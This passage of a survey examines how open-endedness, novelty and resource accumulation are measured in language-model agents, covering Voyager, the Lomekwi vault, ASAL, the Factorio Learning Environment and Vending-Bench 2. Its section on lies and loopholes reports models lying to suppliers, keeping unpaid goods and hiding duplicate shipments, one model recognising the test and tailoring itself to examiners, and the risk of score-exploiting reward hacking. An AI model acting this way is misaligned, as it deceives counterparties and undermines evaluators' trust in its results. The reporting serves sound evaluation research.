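- Curiosity, C, is the probability that the agent gets hold of the tool's ingredients.
- Recognition, R, is the probability that it builds the tool once it has the ingredients.
- Efficiency, E, is the probability that it completes the task once it has built the tool.
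- Grind, G, is the probability that it completes the task without the tool.

The overall probability of success, S, is then:

S = C × R × E + G

The formula is exact because an agent cannot build the tool without first holding the ingredients.

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues apply this to Voyager using the example of rotten flesh, an item that zombies drop when they die. Curiosity is the chance of seeing a zombie. Recognition is the chance of realizing, after seeing one, that zombies drop rotten flesh. Efficiency is the chance of killing one after realizing this. If an agent already knows what zombies drop, its recognition is 100%, so with 80% curiosity and 50% efficiency it gets rotten flesh this way 40% of the time. If its recognition is only 10%, it succeeds 4% of the time.

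Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues call recognition trivial in Voyager's case because GPT-4 already had the knowledge it needed. The prompt for checking results even included an example in which rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof that the agent has killed a zombie.

The example also shows a weakness in the formula. A newcomer to Minecraft would probably kill a zombie in self-defence and only then see what it drops. The formula counts this as grind because the success came before the recognition, even though it is a valid discovery. The division works better for tools that an agent has to assemble than for facts that it can learn by accident.

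### A vault and a division problem

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues built a text game to measure recognition without help from memory. They called it Lomekwi, after the site of the earliest known tool use. The agent is in a vault with nine to eleven locked doors and must open them all. Examining a door produces a random key and a shard. There are two to four types of shard, and one particular pair combines into a machine that supplies the key to any door. The instructions do not mention the machine, and the agent can also succeed by examining doors until it has every key.

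With ten doors, the agent has 47 actions. It needs ten to open the doors, which leaves 37 for examinations and gives it an 81% chance of finding all the keys. The machine is the safer route because, even with four types of shard and the worst luck in combining them, the agent would have a 99% chance of finding the shards it needs in time.

Every object has a random single letter for a name, so the model cannot rely on its training data. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues first tried invented words, but Claude Opus built a fantasy story around them, including a "rune-sphere" that did not exist in the game. Random strings of characters were worse, because the model lost track of the items it held and failed in all 40 attempts. With single letters, it succeeded in 26 of 40.

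They then tested three Claude models and seven Qwen models, with 180 games each. Larger models were generally more successful, curious and efficient, but they were less likely to build the machine once they had the right shards. Claude Opus built it less often than the smaller Claude Haiku. Four of the Qwen models built it so rarely that Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues left them out of these comparisons, so the trend is based on six models.

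Their second experiment gave Qwen models a long-division problem and between 4 and 20 unlabelled tools, one of which would return the answer. Recognition meant calling that tool before submitting an answer. In the Qwen3.5 family, recognition fell from 29% in the smallest model to 2% in the largest, while overall success rose from 46% to 88%. The largest model did the division itself in most cases. Two older families followed a less regular pattern, but their largest models also rarely tried the tools.

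Recognition in the largest Qwen3.5 model rose from 2% to 60% when the prompt added that exactly one tool could solve the problem. The model could already search, but the original prompt gave it no reason to. "Recognition" is therefore a misleading name for this measure. With meaningless labels, an agent has nothing to recognize until it tries something, so the score mostly reflects how readily it experiments.

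That willingness is still worth measuring, and it complicates any count of discoveries, because a capable agent may discover less than a weak one when its existing methods already work. There must be other reasons too, since the largest model in Qwen3, one of the older families, solved none of its 180 problems by hand and still rarely tried the tools. All the models in the division experiment had fewer than 35 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

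Renaming everything is practical in a small vault but much harder in Minecraft, where a model could recognize the game from its recipes and terrain. As an easier precaution, the experimenter could ask the model before the run how to obtain each item, then report one count for items it could already explain and another for the rest. The experimenter could also change some recipes at random as a further check, because an agent that relied on memory would keep trying the old ones.

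## Novelty as what an observer fails to predict

A remembered recipe and a discovery each add one item to Voyager's count, but only the discovery would surprise someone who already knew the recipe. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, by Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, accounts for prior knowledge by defining open-endedness relative to an observer. A system is open-ended for that observer if its products are novel and learnable. They are novel if later ones are harder to predict from a fixed history, and learnable if a longer history makes each one easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues took the idea from Lisa Soros's remark that an open-ended system surprises us in ways that make sense in retrospect.

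### The two inequalities

The observer sees the products one at a time and keeps a model that predicts later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products, and let E be the average over the system's randomness.

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later product T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

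Here are some invented errors that fit both conditions:

| Products seen so far | Error on product 4 | Error on product 5 | Error on product 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Novelty means that errors increase along each row, and learnability means that they decrease down each column. The system is open-ended if both patterns continue forever. As with Geb, no finite run can establish that, so Hughes and colleagues also define open-endedness up to a stated time. They put the limit at about a month of training for AdA, an agent that learns many different tasks in a simulated 3D world, because its novelty starts to level off then.

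The novelty condition is weaker than it looks, because errors of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, which never reach 2, would satisfy it. The learnability condition is very strict, since a single extra product that made the observer's predictions worse would violate it. Hughes and colleagues suggest a version that allows occasional exceptions.

What counts as interesting depends on how the observer measures prediction error. A research student following another lab's papers tries to predict the methods and ignores the font, so a new font adds no novelty. The observer has to choose this measure without knowing the system. Otherwise, an observer could ignore what the system produces, make up better products and call the system open-ended.

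### Noise, lessons and Go

Suppose the system is a television that shows random noise. The observer gradually learns that every pattern of dots is equally likely, so its predictions improve for a while. But frame 1,000 is no harder to predict than frame 100, so the noise is not novel. This definition of novelty therefore has an advantage over simple measures of surprise, which can keep a curious agent watching the screen indefinitely.

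Suppose somebody keeps switching the television to a new channel, each with its own arbitrary kind of randomness. Every switch may surprise the observer, but watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one. The output is novel but not learnable, so this television fails too.

A fixed course of lessons does better. Hughes and colleagues imagine a person reading today's Wikipedia in order of increasing difficulty. The articles keep surprising the reader, and earlier ones help with later ones, so the course is both novel and learnable until the reader's memory is full. Learnability then fails because the reader starts forgetting earlier material. For example, someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will find the article on the chain rule harder. In a narrow subject such as elliptic curve cryptography, the reader would eventually understand every article, and novelty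 would end.

The Wikipedia case is a reason to worry about scoring language-model agents this way. The course passes for as long as the reader can keep up, even though nobody invents anything during it. An agent that recited its training data in a sensible order would pass in the same way.

Hughes and colleagues use AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as their example of a system that passes. Its products are the successive versions of its strategy during training. Expert players find its moves surprising and play better against it by studying them, but it keeps finding strategies that beat people who have studied the earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues base this verdict on what is known about the game and do not calculate the prediction errors.

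The same Go program is open-ended for an expert but not for an oracle or an average player. An oracle that already knew the perfect strategy, and predicted how each version of the program would fare against it, would never find anything novel. An average player would be surprised earlier than the expert, but would eventually stop learning because the play had become too strange to follow.

Hughes and colleagues also apply this to language models. A model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for an observer who can model that dataset, though it may seem open-ended to people, who remember far less. They add that new material in a model's context could change this.

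### Surprise without improvement

In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object that novelty and learnability do not show whether an agent is getting better at anything. An agent could keep producing new, learnable strategies without acquiring any information that improves its results.

Their alternative measures how much an agent must know to perform as well as it does. They study bandits, where an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives an uncertain reward. The bit-equivalent of a reward level is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to choose actions with that average reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the bit-equivalent, averaged over time, grow in proportion to time.

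With 1,024 possible actions, specifying the best one takes at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. The bit-equivalent therefore never exceeds 10, and the environment is not open-ended, however much else there is to learn about it. An example of an open-ended environment is one with an endless list of options, each worth −1 on average, where the agent can take any finite set of them. Taking options at random loses points on average, but there are always more good ones to find.

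This matches capability growth better than surprise does, but it requires a reward, so it suits worlds with a number to maximize and not an island with no task.

### ASAL and distance between images

Calculating the two inequalities requires an observer that makes predictions, but most practical methods measure distance instead. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known of these methods, ASAL, in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*. ASAL uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to turn each image into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Images that look alike to people tend to have similar embeddings.

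ASAL takes images of a simulation as it runs and finds the most similar earlier image for each one. The less similar these pairs are on average, the more open-ended the simulation. *Cultural Alien Sampler* (2025) applies the same idea to the prompts and pictures of an art-making agent, and writes it as:

novelty(t) = 1 − the highest similarity between item t and any earlier item

Suppose image 2 has a similarity of 0.9 to image 1, image 3 has similarities of 0.6 and 0.7 to the first two, and image 4 is identical to image 1. Images 2, 3 and 4 then have novelty scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0, an average of about 0.13. Returning to an earlier state scores 0, so once a simulation starts repeating a cycle, every further image scores 0.

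Kumar and colleagues tested this on relatives of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is on or off. For each of nine possible counts of live neighbours, a rule specifies whether a live cell survives and whether a dead one comes alive. That makes 18 yes-or-no choices and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 rules, few enough to score them all. The Game of Life ranked in the top 5%. This is encouraging but not very precise, because the top 5% contains about 13,000 rules.

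They also compared CLIP with raw pixels. The rule found with pixels soon settled down, while the one found with CLIP kept moving further than the Game of Life did. But they plotted these paths in CLIP's own representation, which favours the rule CLIP had selected. In a separate search for varied simulations, both CLIP and a second vision model produced visibly better variety than pixels. This is fairer evidence, though the variety was judged by eye.

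Distance differs from the definition in two ways. First, it does not test learnability. Two screens of noise probably have similar embeddings, so noise would score badly, but that depends on the vision model rather than the formula. Second, distance rewards predictable change, so a shape that turned steadily from red to blue would keep earning points.

The embedding space also limits how long average novelty can stay high. On a circle, only six directions can be at least 60 degrees apart. An embedding with hundreds of dimensions has room for vastly more, but the number is still finite for any minimum distance. Average novelty must therefore fall towards zero in a long enough run, even if the simulation keeps producing new things.

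*Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (2026) uses a measure of novelty that is closer to prediction. It trains a probability model on images from half of the competitions and scores images from the other half by how improbable they are under the model. It also warns that an unusual image is not necessarily valuable.

### Comparing the measures with human ratings

Bhushan, Zhang and Wang tested several such measures against people in *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (August 2026). Their agents worked on ten machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, for eight hours and up to ten attempts per run. Each attempt started with a new plan and ended when the code produced a valid score.

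Three annotators with machine-learning experience rated how much each of 300 attempts differed from the earlier attempts in its run, on a scale from 0 (adjusting a setting) to 4 (rethinking the whole problem). They agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Bhushan and colleagues then calculated how closely each automatic measure's ranking of the attempts matched the annotators' ranking. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

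| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 as judge | 0.73 |
| GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2 or Qwen3-235B as judge | 0.69 to 0.70 |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 0.54 |
| Embedding distance to the nearest earlier attempt | 0.64 |
| Embedding distance to the average of earlier attempts | 0.59 |
| Average embedding distance to all earlier attempts | 0.50 |
| Concepts, scored by distance from earlier concepts | 0.54 |
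| Concepts, share that are entirely new | 0.51 |

For the concept measures, a small model listed the main ideas in each attempt, such as "cross-validation". If one of four listed ideas had not appeared before, the attempt scored 0.25 for its share of new concepts. The model did not always describe the same idea in the same words, which weakened these measures. Another measure, based on a graph of similar attempts, had a correlation of −0.33 because it gave higher scores to attempts that resembled many earlier ones.

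The GPT-5 judge performed best, but not by much. Its 95% confidence interval was 0.68 to 0.78, compared with 0.57 to 0.70 for nearest-attempt distance. Distance also takes far less compute, since the judge must reread every earlier attempt each time. Using the judge for every comparison would be hard to justify, so Bhushan and colleagues recommend using embeddings to find the most similar earlier work and the judge to decide how different the new attempt is.

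They used the combined method to compare the agents with 877 to 3,747 public human solutions per competition. GPT-5's attempts averaged 1.42 for novelty, against 0.74 for solutions by human gold medallists. But only 21% of its runs were good enough for any medal, and changes in novelty from one attempt to the next were almost unrelated to changes in performance.

As a control, Bhushan and colleagues took solutions that agents had written for one competition and scored their novelty against human solutions to a different one. These solutions averaged 2.39, well above any agent working on the right problem. The researchers reasonably treat this gap as a sign that agents working on the right problem were not just producing irrelevant solutions. It also means that the easiest way to score highly for novelty is to do something irrelevant. The performance score would reveal this in a competition,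 but an environment without a task has no such score.

Here too, measured novelty depends on the unit of comparison. In *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026), between 84% and 96% of the models' proposed changes were new when the judge compared exact modifications, but only 22% to 48% were new when it compared just the variable changed. Prompt wording also affects scores in *AlienBench* (2026), which asks models to invent alien creatures, even though the paper reports very close agreement among three judges.

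### Growth in complexity and undecidability

Other researchers leave out the observer and define open-endedness as complexity that grows without limit. *Zipf's law, unbounded complexity and open-ended evolution* (2016) requires the complexity of a system's whole history to keep increasing. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, by Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, instead considers the complexity of the system's current state, which must eventually exceed any level it has already reached.

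The program that prints every string meets this condition, so they propose a stronger one that also requires complexity never to fall back far. Their measures give low values to both random and regular strings. One such measure, sophistication, splits a short description of an object into a program that captures its structure and data that have none, and counts only the program's length.

They call a system adapted when a short program can work out the environment from the system's state. Their main theorem is that if a system's adapted states show strong open-endedness, no algorithm can compute when they occur. The proof runs roughly as follows:

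1. Suppose an algorithm could compute the time of the i-th adapted state for every i.
2. A fixed program, together with the number i, would then be enough to describe that state.
3. For infinitely many values of i, the number has no pattern, so all the structure is in the fixed program.
4. The sophistication of those states therefore hardly grows, at most with the logarithm of the logarithm of i.
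5. Complexity keeps falling back to a low level, which contradicts strong open-endedness.

Even a partial algorithm can identify only a limited number of the adapted states, so an automatic checker could not keep confirming forever that such a system was still adapting.

No algorithm can always tell whether a system is open-ended. The theorem does not directly establish this, but a simpler argument does. For any computer program, we can build a world that produces something more complex each time the program completes a step, and freezes if the program stops. An algorithm that always judged such worlds correctly would also reveal whether any given program ever stops, which no algorithm can do. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues make a similar point about living things, that we can know an organism has failed to adapt once it is extinct, but we may never know that it will keep adapting.

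These results rule out a universal certificate, but it is still possible to prove things about particular systems. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that counts upwards will never repeat itself. The results also do not limit what anyone can measure in a finite run. The theorem assumes infinitely many possible states, which no real computer has, and the one example of strong open-endedness that Hernández-Orozco and colleagues offer could not run on a computer.

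*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* goes further and suggests that mechanisms linked to undecidability may promote open-endedness. This does not follow from the theorem, because a property that every strongly open-ended system must have may also be present in many dull ones.

Measures such as sophistication are not computable either, so researchers use substitutes. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2025) uses file compression and a version of evolutionary activity to search for varied simulated worlds. But if compressed size is the only measure, pure noise gets the highest complexity score.

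Hughes and colleagues have a version of their definition that avoids this problem. Products are novel if later ones take more bits to encode given a fixed history, and learnable if a longer history reduces the number of bits. Noise isn't learnable because a longer history doesn't shorten its encoding. This version also measures growing complexity, but relative to what an observer already knows, so the two approaches are closer than they first appear.

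### When the observer resembles the agent

Hughes and colleagues suggest language models as observers, and TerraLingua uses one. The main advantage of a model similar to the agent is that it was trained on much of the same material. A game of basketball set up by an agent on Cloos and colleagues' island would not be surprising to such an observer, but the agents' mid-jump throws probably would be, at least until it had been given a description of the first one. Counting activities would not show this difference between the game and the throws.

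An experimenter could give the observer the log of the first ten sessions, measure how improbable it rates each program or note from later sessions, then extend the log and measure again. The important result is how much the observer's surprise falls as it reads more of the run. The absolute level of surprise means little, because an agent that picks names at random is always somewhat surprising.

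As a control, the experimenter should also give the observer an equally long log from a different world. If that log reduces the observer's surprise just as much, the observer has learned only the agent's habits, not what the agent found in its own world.

Bhushan and colleagues considered measuring surprise from the agent's current memory but rejected the idea because a method the agent had tried and forgotten would look new when the agent tried it again. An outside observer with the full log avoids this problem, but only while the log fits in its context window. Their judge dropped the code of the oldest attempts when the history exceeded 128,000 tokens, and a run of several weeks would produce a far longer history.

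An observer similar to the agent also makes the same mistakes. If neither model recognizes that two programs do the same thing, the second program counts as novel. Bhushan and colleagues checked whether GPT-5 favours its own work. It scored its own attempts 0.13 points higher than DeepSeek did and Qwen's attempts 0.30 points higher, so it showed no favouritism. This comparison does not rule out mistakes that both judges make.

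An agent that knows which observer will score its work can also tailor the work to that observer, and a model from the same family is well placed to guess what the observer will score as new. *Creative Priming* (2026) guards against a related problem by using one embedding model for training rewards and a different one for evaluation. A sandbox experiment could likewise use two frozen observers, one from the agent's family and one from another, and have people rate a sample of the results. People are also needed because, if the agent becomes much more capable than its observer, its work may stop being learnable to the observer and look like noise.

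Surprise is a poor way to detect resource accumulation. An agent that doubled its money every session would soon be completely predictable, so its novelty would fall to zero while its wealth kept growing.

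## Factory output and money as scores without a ceiling

The most direct way to detect resource accumulation is to count what an agent has made or earned. Two well-known environments for language-model agents do this. In the Factorio Learning Environment, an agent builds a factory and scores points for everything it produces. In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a vending machine and is scored on the money in its bank account. Both environments state the goal in the instructions, but neither goal can be completed.

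### Building the largest factory possible

Factorio is a computer game about automation, set in a world with raw materials such as iron ore, coal and water. Players start by gathering and crafting by hand, then build drills, furnaces and assembly machines and link them into longer and longer production chains. Launching a rocket takes about ten million units of raw material, and the game has an endless list of technologies to research.

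In *Factorio Learning Environment*, Hopkins, Bakler and Khan (2025) connected language models to the game Factorio because they expected other benchmarks to become too easy. Most tasks have a finished state, and once several models can reach it, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, but a factory can always be made larger. A beginner's factory handles about 30 units of resources per minute and an advanced one millions per second, so they hoped scores would still differ by orders of magnitude even after agents had become much more capable.

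An agent acts by writing short Python programs that inspect the world or change it, for example by placing a drill on the nearest iron ore. The game runs each program and returns its printed output and any error messages. Each program is one step. The agent sees its last 32 steps in full, plus a summary of about 1,024 tokens covering everything earlier. It can also save functions for later use.

The environment has two modes. Lab play consists of 33 bounded tasks, such as producing a certain item at a certain speed. In open play, the agent starts on a map of four trillion squares and is told to "build the largest factory possible". Open play still has a ceiling, since the map is finite and the software leaves out some advanced equipment, such as trains, but the agents stayed so far below it that it didn't affect the results.

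### What a point is worth

The production score adds up the value of all the items the agent and its machines have produced, at prices the game calculates. Items with longer production chains have higher prices. For example, one agent built a plant that turned coal and petroleum gas into 40 plastic bars per minute. The raw materials alone would have given it 224 points, but with the plastic it got 352, or 57% more. An agent can raise its score by producing more of the same thing or by processing its materials further.

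The score alone isn't enough to tell which of these an agent did, so Hopkins and colleagues also count milestones. An agent reaches a milestone when it produces a type of item for the first time or completes a new technology. This is close to Voyager's item count, except that the technologies never run out. Each tier of research takes roughly twice as many resources as the one before, so an agent that doubles its total output can complete only about one more tier. The production score can therefore grow enormously while the milestone count rises slowly.

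Hopkins and colleagues tested six models in early 2025, running each one eight times for up to 5,000 steps, and reported medians. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 293,206 points and 28 milestones. Llama 3.3 70B made nearly as many kinds of things, reaching 26 milestones, but its production lines never grew beyond about three machines, and it scored 54,998 points, less than a fifth of Claude's total.

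Some of the weaker results came from agents choosing poor goals. Gemini 2.0 Flash spent 100 steps making more than 300 wooden chests by hand. Gemini and DeepSeek-V3 could automate simple production in lab play, where the task required it, but rarely tried to in open play. The open-play score therefore depends on what an agent decides to attempt as well as what it can build. Agents also did worse when they repeated mistakes. GPT-4o once misused the same function for 78 steps in a row and got the same error message every time.

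These models are several generations old, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. The Factorio Learning Environment Team's *Multi-Agent Factorio* (2025) reports results for a few newer models, but only in lab play, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 29.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.9%.

### A vending machine for a year

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) gave agents an easier job that lasted much longer. They had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Each task was simple, but a full run took more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed because the agent misread a delivery schedule, forgot its orders or went into a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection with when the model's context window filled up, so Petersson concluded that memory limits were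 probably not the cause.

In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email and moves goods from storage to the machine. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

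Andon Labs averages the final balance over five or six runs per model. It published several new scores in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead and Claude Fable 5.2 was twelfth, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元. The table lists some of the scores.

| Model | Approximate average balance after one year |
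|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

In 2025 an agent did well if it avoided a breakdown. The best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year without getting worse, and they find good prices by haggling persistently or looking for better suppliers. Claude Fable 5.2 negotiated poorly and paid 40% more for the same goods. Staying coherent through thousands of messages no longer seems to be the main obstacle for the leading models, at least in a business this simple.

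The score doesn't include the cost of running the agent. GPT-6 Sol earned 93% of GPT-6 Astra's balance at about an eighth of the cost, $104 per run compared with $810.

The money an agent can make is limited in practice, even though the rules set no maximum. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in the year, nearly four times the best model's balance. The agent has one machine, and customers will buy only so much from it each day, so once the machine is well stocked, extra money in the bank does little to increase sales. In Factorio, by contrast, an agent can keep turning its output into more machines.

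### Slopes on a growth curve

Hopkins and colleagues plot the production score against the number of steps with logarithmic scales on both axes. On such a plot, equal distances represent multiplication by equal factors. If the total is S₁ at step t₁ and S₂ at step t₂, the slope between the two points is:

slope = log(S₂ / S₁) / log(t₂ / t₁)

A factory with constant output has a slope of 1, because its total doubles whenever the number of steps doubles. A factory that produces twice as much from the start has a higher line with the same slope. A slope above 1 usually means that the rate of output is rising. If an agent has 1,000 points at step 100 and 32,000 at step 1,000, its total has grown 32-fold while the number of steps has grown tenfold, so the slope is log 32 / log 10, or about 1.5. If the slope is the same throughout, output rises from about 15 points per step at step 100 to about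 48 at step 1,000.

A delay before production or a starting balance can distort the slope. Suppose an agent spends 100 steps preparing and then produces 10 points per step. It has 1,000 points at step 200 and 3,000 at step 400, which gives a slope of about 1.6 even though it produced at a constant rate once it started. Starting money lowers the slope instead. A vending business that begins with $500 and earns $40 per day has $900 on day 10 and $4,500 on day 100, which gives a slope of only 0.7. An experimenter should therefore subtract the starting balance and measure time from when production starts.

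Hopkins and colleagues report that Claude was the only model to invest consistently in research during open play. It began using electric drills at around step 3,000, and its score then rose from about 200,000 to 300,000, which they present as the result of that investment. But its score rose by about 67 points per step over the first 3,000 steps and only 50 per step over the remaining 2,000. The slope over that final stretch is about 0.8. The drills may still have helped, since output might otherwise have fallen further, but these rounded figures show no acceleration.

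Steps in the Factorio environment use different amounts of game time, and machines produce more during a long step than a short one. An agent could therefore get more points per step from the same factory by taking slower actions, so evaluators should plot the total against game time as well as steps.

### Why short runs mislead

Exponential growth means that the total doubles in equal periods. On a plot with two logarithmic scales it bends upwards, and on a plot where only the score has a logarithmic scale it is a straight line. Saturating growth flattens on both plots as it approaches its ceiling. One common saturating curve is the logistic:

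S(t) = K / (1 + (K / S₀ − 1) × 2^(−t / d))

Here S₀ is the total at the start, K is the ceiling and d is the initial doubling time. The table compares logistic growth with exponential growth. Both curves start at 100 points with a doubling time of 100 steps, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 100,000.

| Steps | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 300 | 800 | 794 |
| 500 | 3,200 | 3,104 |
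| 700 | 12,800 | 11,358 |
| 1,000 | 102,400 | 50,618 |
| 1,500 | 3,276,800 | 97,041 |

At step 500, the two totals differ by 3%. Andon Labs gives GPT-6 Astra's average balance a margin of about 7% in either direction, and that much noise would hide the difference between these curves. By step 1,500, one total is more than 30 times the other. An experimenter who stopped at step 500 could justify almost any forecast for step 1,500.

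A short stretch of exponential growth can also look like the steady slope of 1.5 in the earlier example. The exponential curve in the table has that slope at around step 216, but its slope keeps increasing and is nearly 7 by step 1,000. A single slope between two points is therefore weak evidence of the kind of growth. Checking whether the slope stays the same as the number of steps grows tenfold is much more informative.

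### Stock, rate and ability

A rising curve may reflect growth in any of three quantities, which are easy to confuse:

- The stock is how much the agent has. A bank balance is a stock. The production score is a running total of output, including goods that the agent has since used up.
- The rate is how much the agent adds per step or per day.
- Ability is what the agent can achieve from given starting resources.

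The rules of the world can make the stock and the rate grow even when the agent's ability stays the same. Suppose a drill produces one iron plate per step and a new drill costs ten plates. A fixed script starts with one drill and spends every plate on more drills. If it can buy fractions of a drill, the number of drills grows by 10% per step. After 50 steps, the script has about 117 drills and produces about 117 times as much per step as it did at the start. The script hasn't changed, and in a new world it would need another 50 steps to reach the same rate.

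An agent's ability can also grow without the rate rising. An agent might become a better miner just as the nearby ore runs out, or a better shopkeeper when its only machine already sells as much as customers want.

To separate ability from what the world has accumulated, an experimenter could run the agent with and without its memory of the run, once in a new world and once in the factory it has built. These are invented results for the next 500 steps:

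| | New world | Existing factory |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without memory of the run | 1,000 points | 40,000 points |
| Agent with memory of the run | 1,100 points | 41,000 points |

In this example, nearly all the growth comes from the factory, which multiplies output by about 40, while the agent's experience adds at most 10%. If the agent with memory had scored 5,000 points in the new world, that would be good evidence that its ability had grown. Running the factory without an agent would also help, since an agent that produces no more than an unattended factory is contributing nothing at that stage.

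The new world is a better test of ability than the existing factory, where an agent with memory has an advantage because it knows where everything is. The new world also needs a different map, or the agent could score higher just by remembering where the ore was. In the Factorio environment, the experimenter would have to decide what counts as memory, because an agent's experience is stored partly in its summary of earlier steps and partly in the functions it has saved. Clearing them one at a time would show which helped. Voyager's test in a new Minecraft world followed much the same logic.

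There is little reason to assume that agents improve much during a long run. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. As of July 2026, Epoch AI had found little evidence that the models learned from experience. This is only one game, but it is a reason to check whether a rising score comes from compounding in the environment before attributing it to learning.

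Comparing models is more straightforward. Every agent on Vending-Bench 2 starts with $500 and has one year, so a large difference in final balances is good evidence of a difference in ability at this job. However, equal gains in dollars don't necessarily reflect equal gains in ability. Andon Labs finds that the record has risen almost linearly, by about $822 per month, but this doesn't mean that models' skill is rising at a constant rate. One better supplier could add thousands of dollars over a year, while a great improvement in planning might add little if the machine is already full.

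### Lies, loopholes and a model that recognized the test

An agent can also raise its total in ways that its designers did not intend. Hopkins and colleagues noted that an agent in Factorio could do this through either the Python interface or the game itself. They observed no direct cheating, although agents occasionally triggered a reset of the game. But they had not trained any model to maximize the score, and they warned others to be careful if they did. Such training would reward a model for exploiting flaws in the interface, or for finding items whose price is high for the effort of making them.

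In Vending-Bench 2, the most obvious problem is dishonesty. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows it made the number up. By this standard, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers. Opus once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for, and Grok recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

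A dollar gained by lying counts the same as any other. According to Andon Labs, GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it earned more than all three of these models, so lying was not necessary for a high score. The balances alone do not show which model was honest, so anyone who uses money as a score should also read a sample of the emails.

Scoring on a fixed date creates another distortion. Under the instructions, only the agent's bank balance at the end of the year matters, so unsold stock adds nothing to its score. A sensible agent would stop restocking shortly before the deadline and sell what it had left, which would make its balance climb faster while the business shrank.

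Claude Fable 5.2 had a different problem. It recognized the test and recalled from the paper that every product had a reference price, a base level of sales and a sensitivity to price changes. It treated a supplier's going out of business as a possible trap and customers' complaints as test questions. Its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Andon Labs believes this caution explains only part of the poor result. Still, Fable's balance partly reflects its guesses about the examiners, which is a counterexample to the assumption that an agent will score higher if it knows the test.

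### When the best strategy is to do nothing

In December 2026, Andon Labs published a version with real money, *Make Me a Million-Bench*. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how three models each started five businesses of their own invention, with $1,000 per business and no human help, and all fifteen lost money.

| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
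|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, mainly because it spent so little. An agent that did nothing would have lost nothing and beaten all three. The ranking is nearly worthless as a measure of business skill, because new businesses usually spend money before they earn it, and 77 hours is too short to tell a bad business from one that has just opened. The number of sales is more informative here, although eleven is still very few.

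An unbounded total is a good measure of competence at the instructed task if agents have enough time and start from the same point. It also measures accumulation directly, unlike activity statistics, item counts and measures of surprise. But it is a poor measure of open-endedness, because an agent could reach any total by making more and more of one product. Milestones partly correct for this, so experimenters should report them alongside the total.

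The total also can't show whether an agent is inclined to accumulate resources. Petersson notes that many hypothetical scenarios of dangerous AI require a system to acquire capital, and a high balance on Vending-Bench is evidence that a model could do so when asked. Hopkins and colleagues suggest using Factorio to study instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals would all find it useful to gather resources. Their open play cannot test that hypothesis, because building a large factory was the final goal. A test would have to give the agents some other goal, or none, and instructions that did not mention the size of the factory.

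## TerraLingua, a society of agents that leaves artifacts

In TerraLingua, language-model agents eat, reproduce and die on a grid, with no total score to maximize. They leave short texts that later agents can read and rewrite. Researchers at Cognizant AI Lab published the first experiments in March 2026. They scored the texts for novelty, complexity and descent from earlier texts, and populations that did well on one score often did badly on another.

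### Food, death and notes

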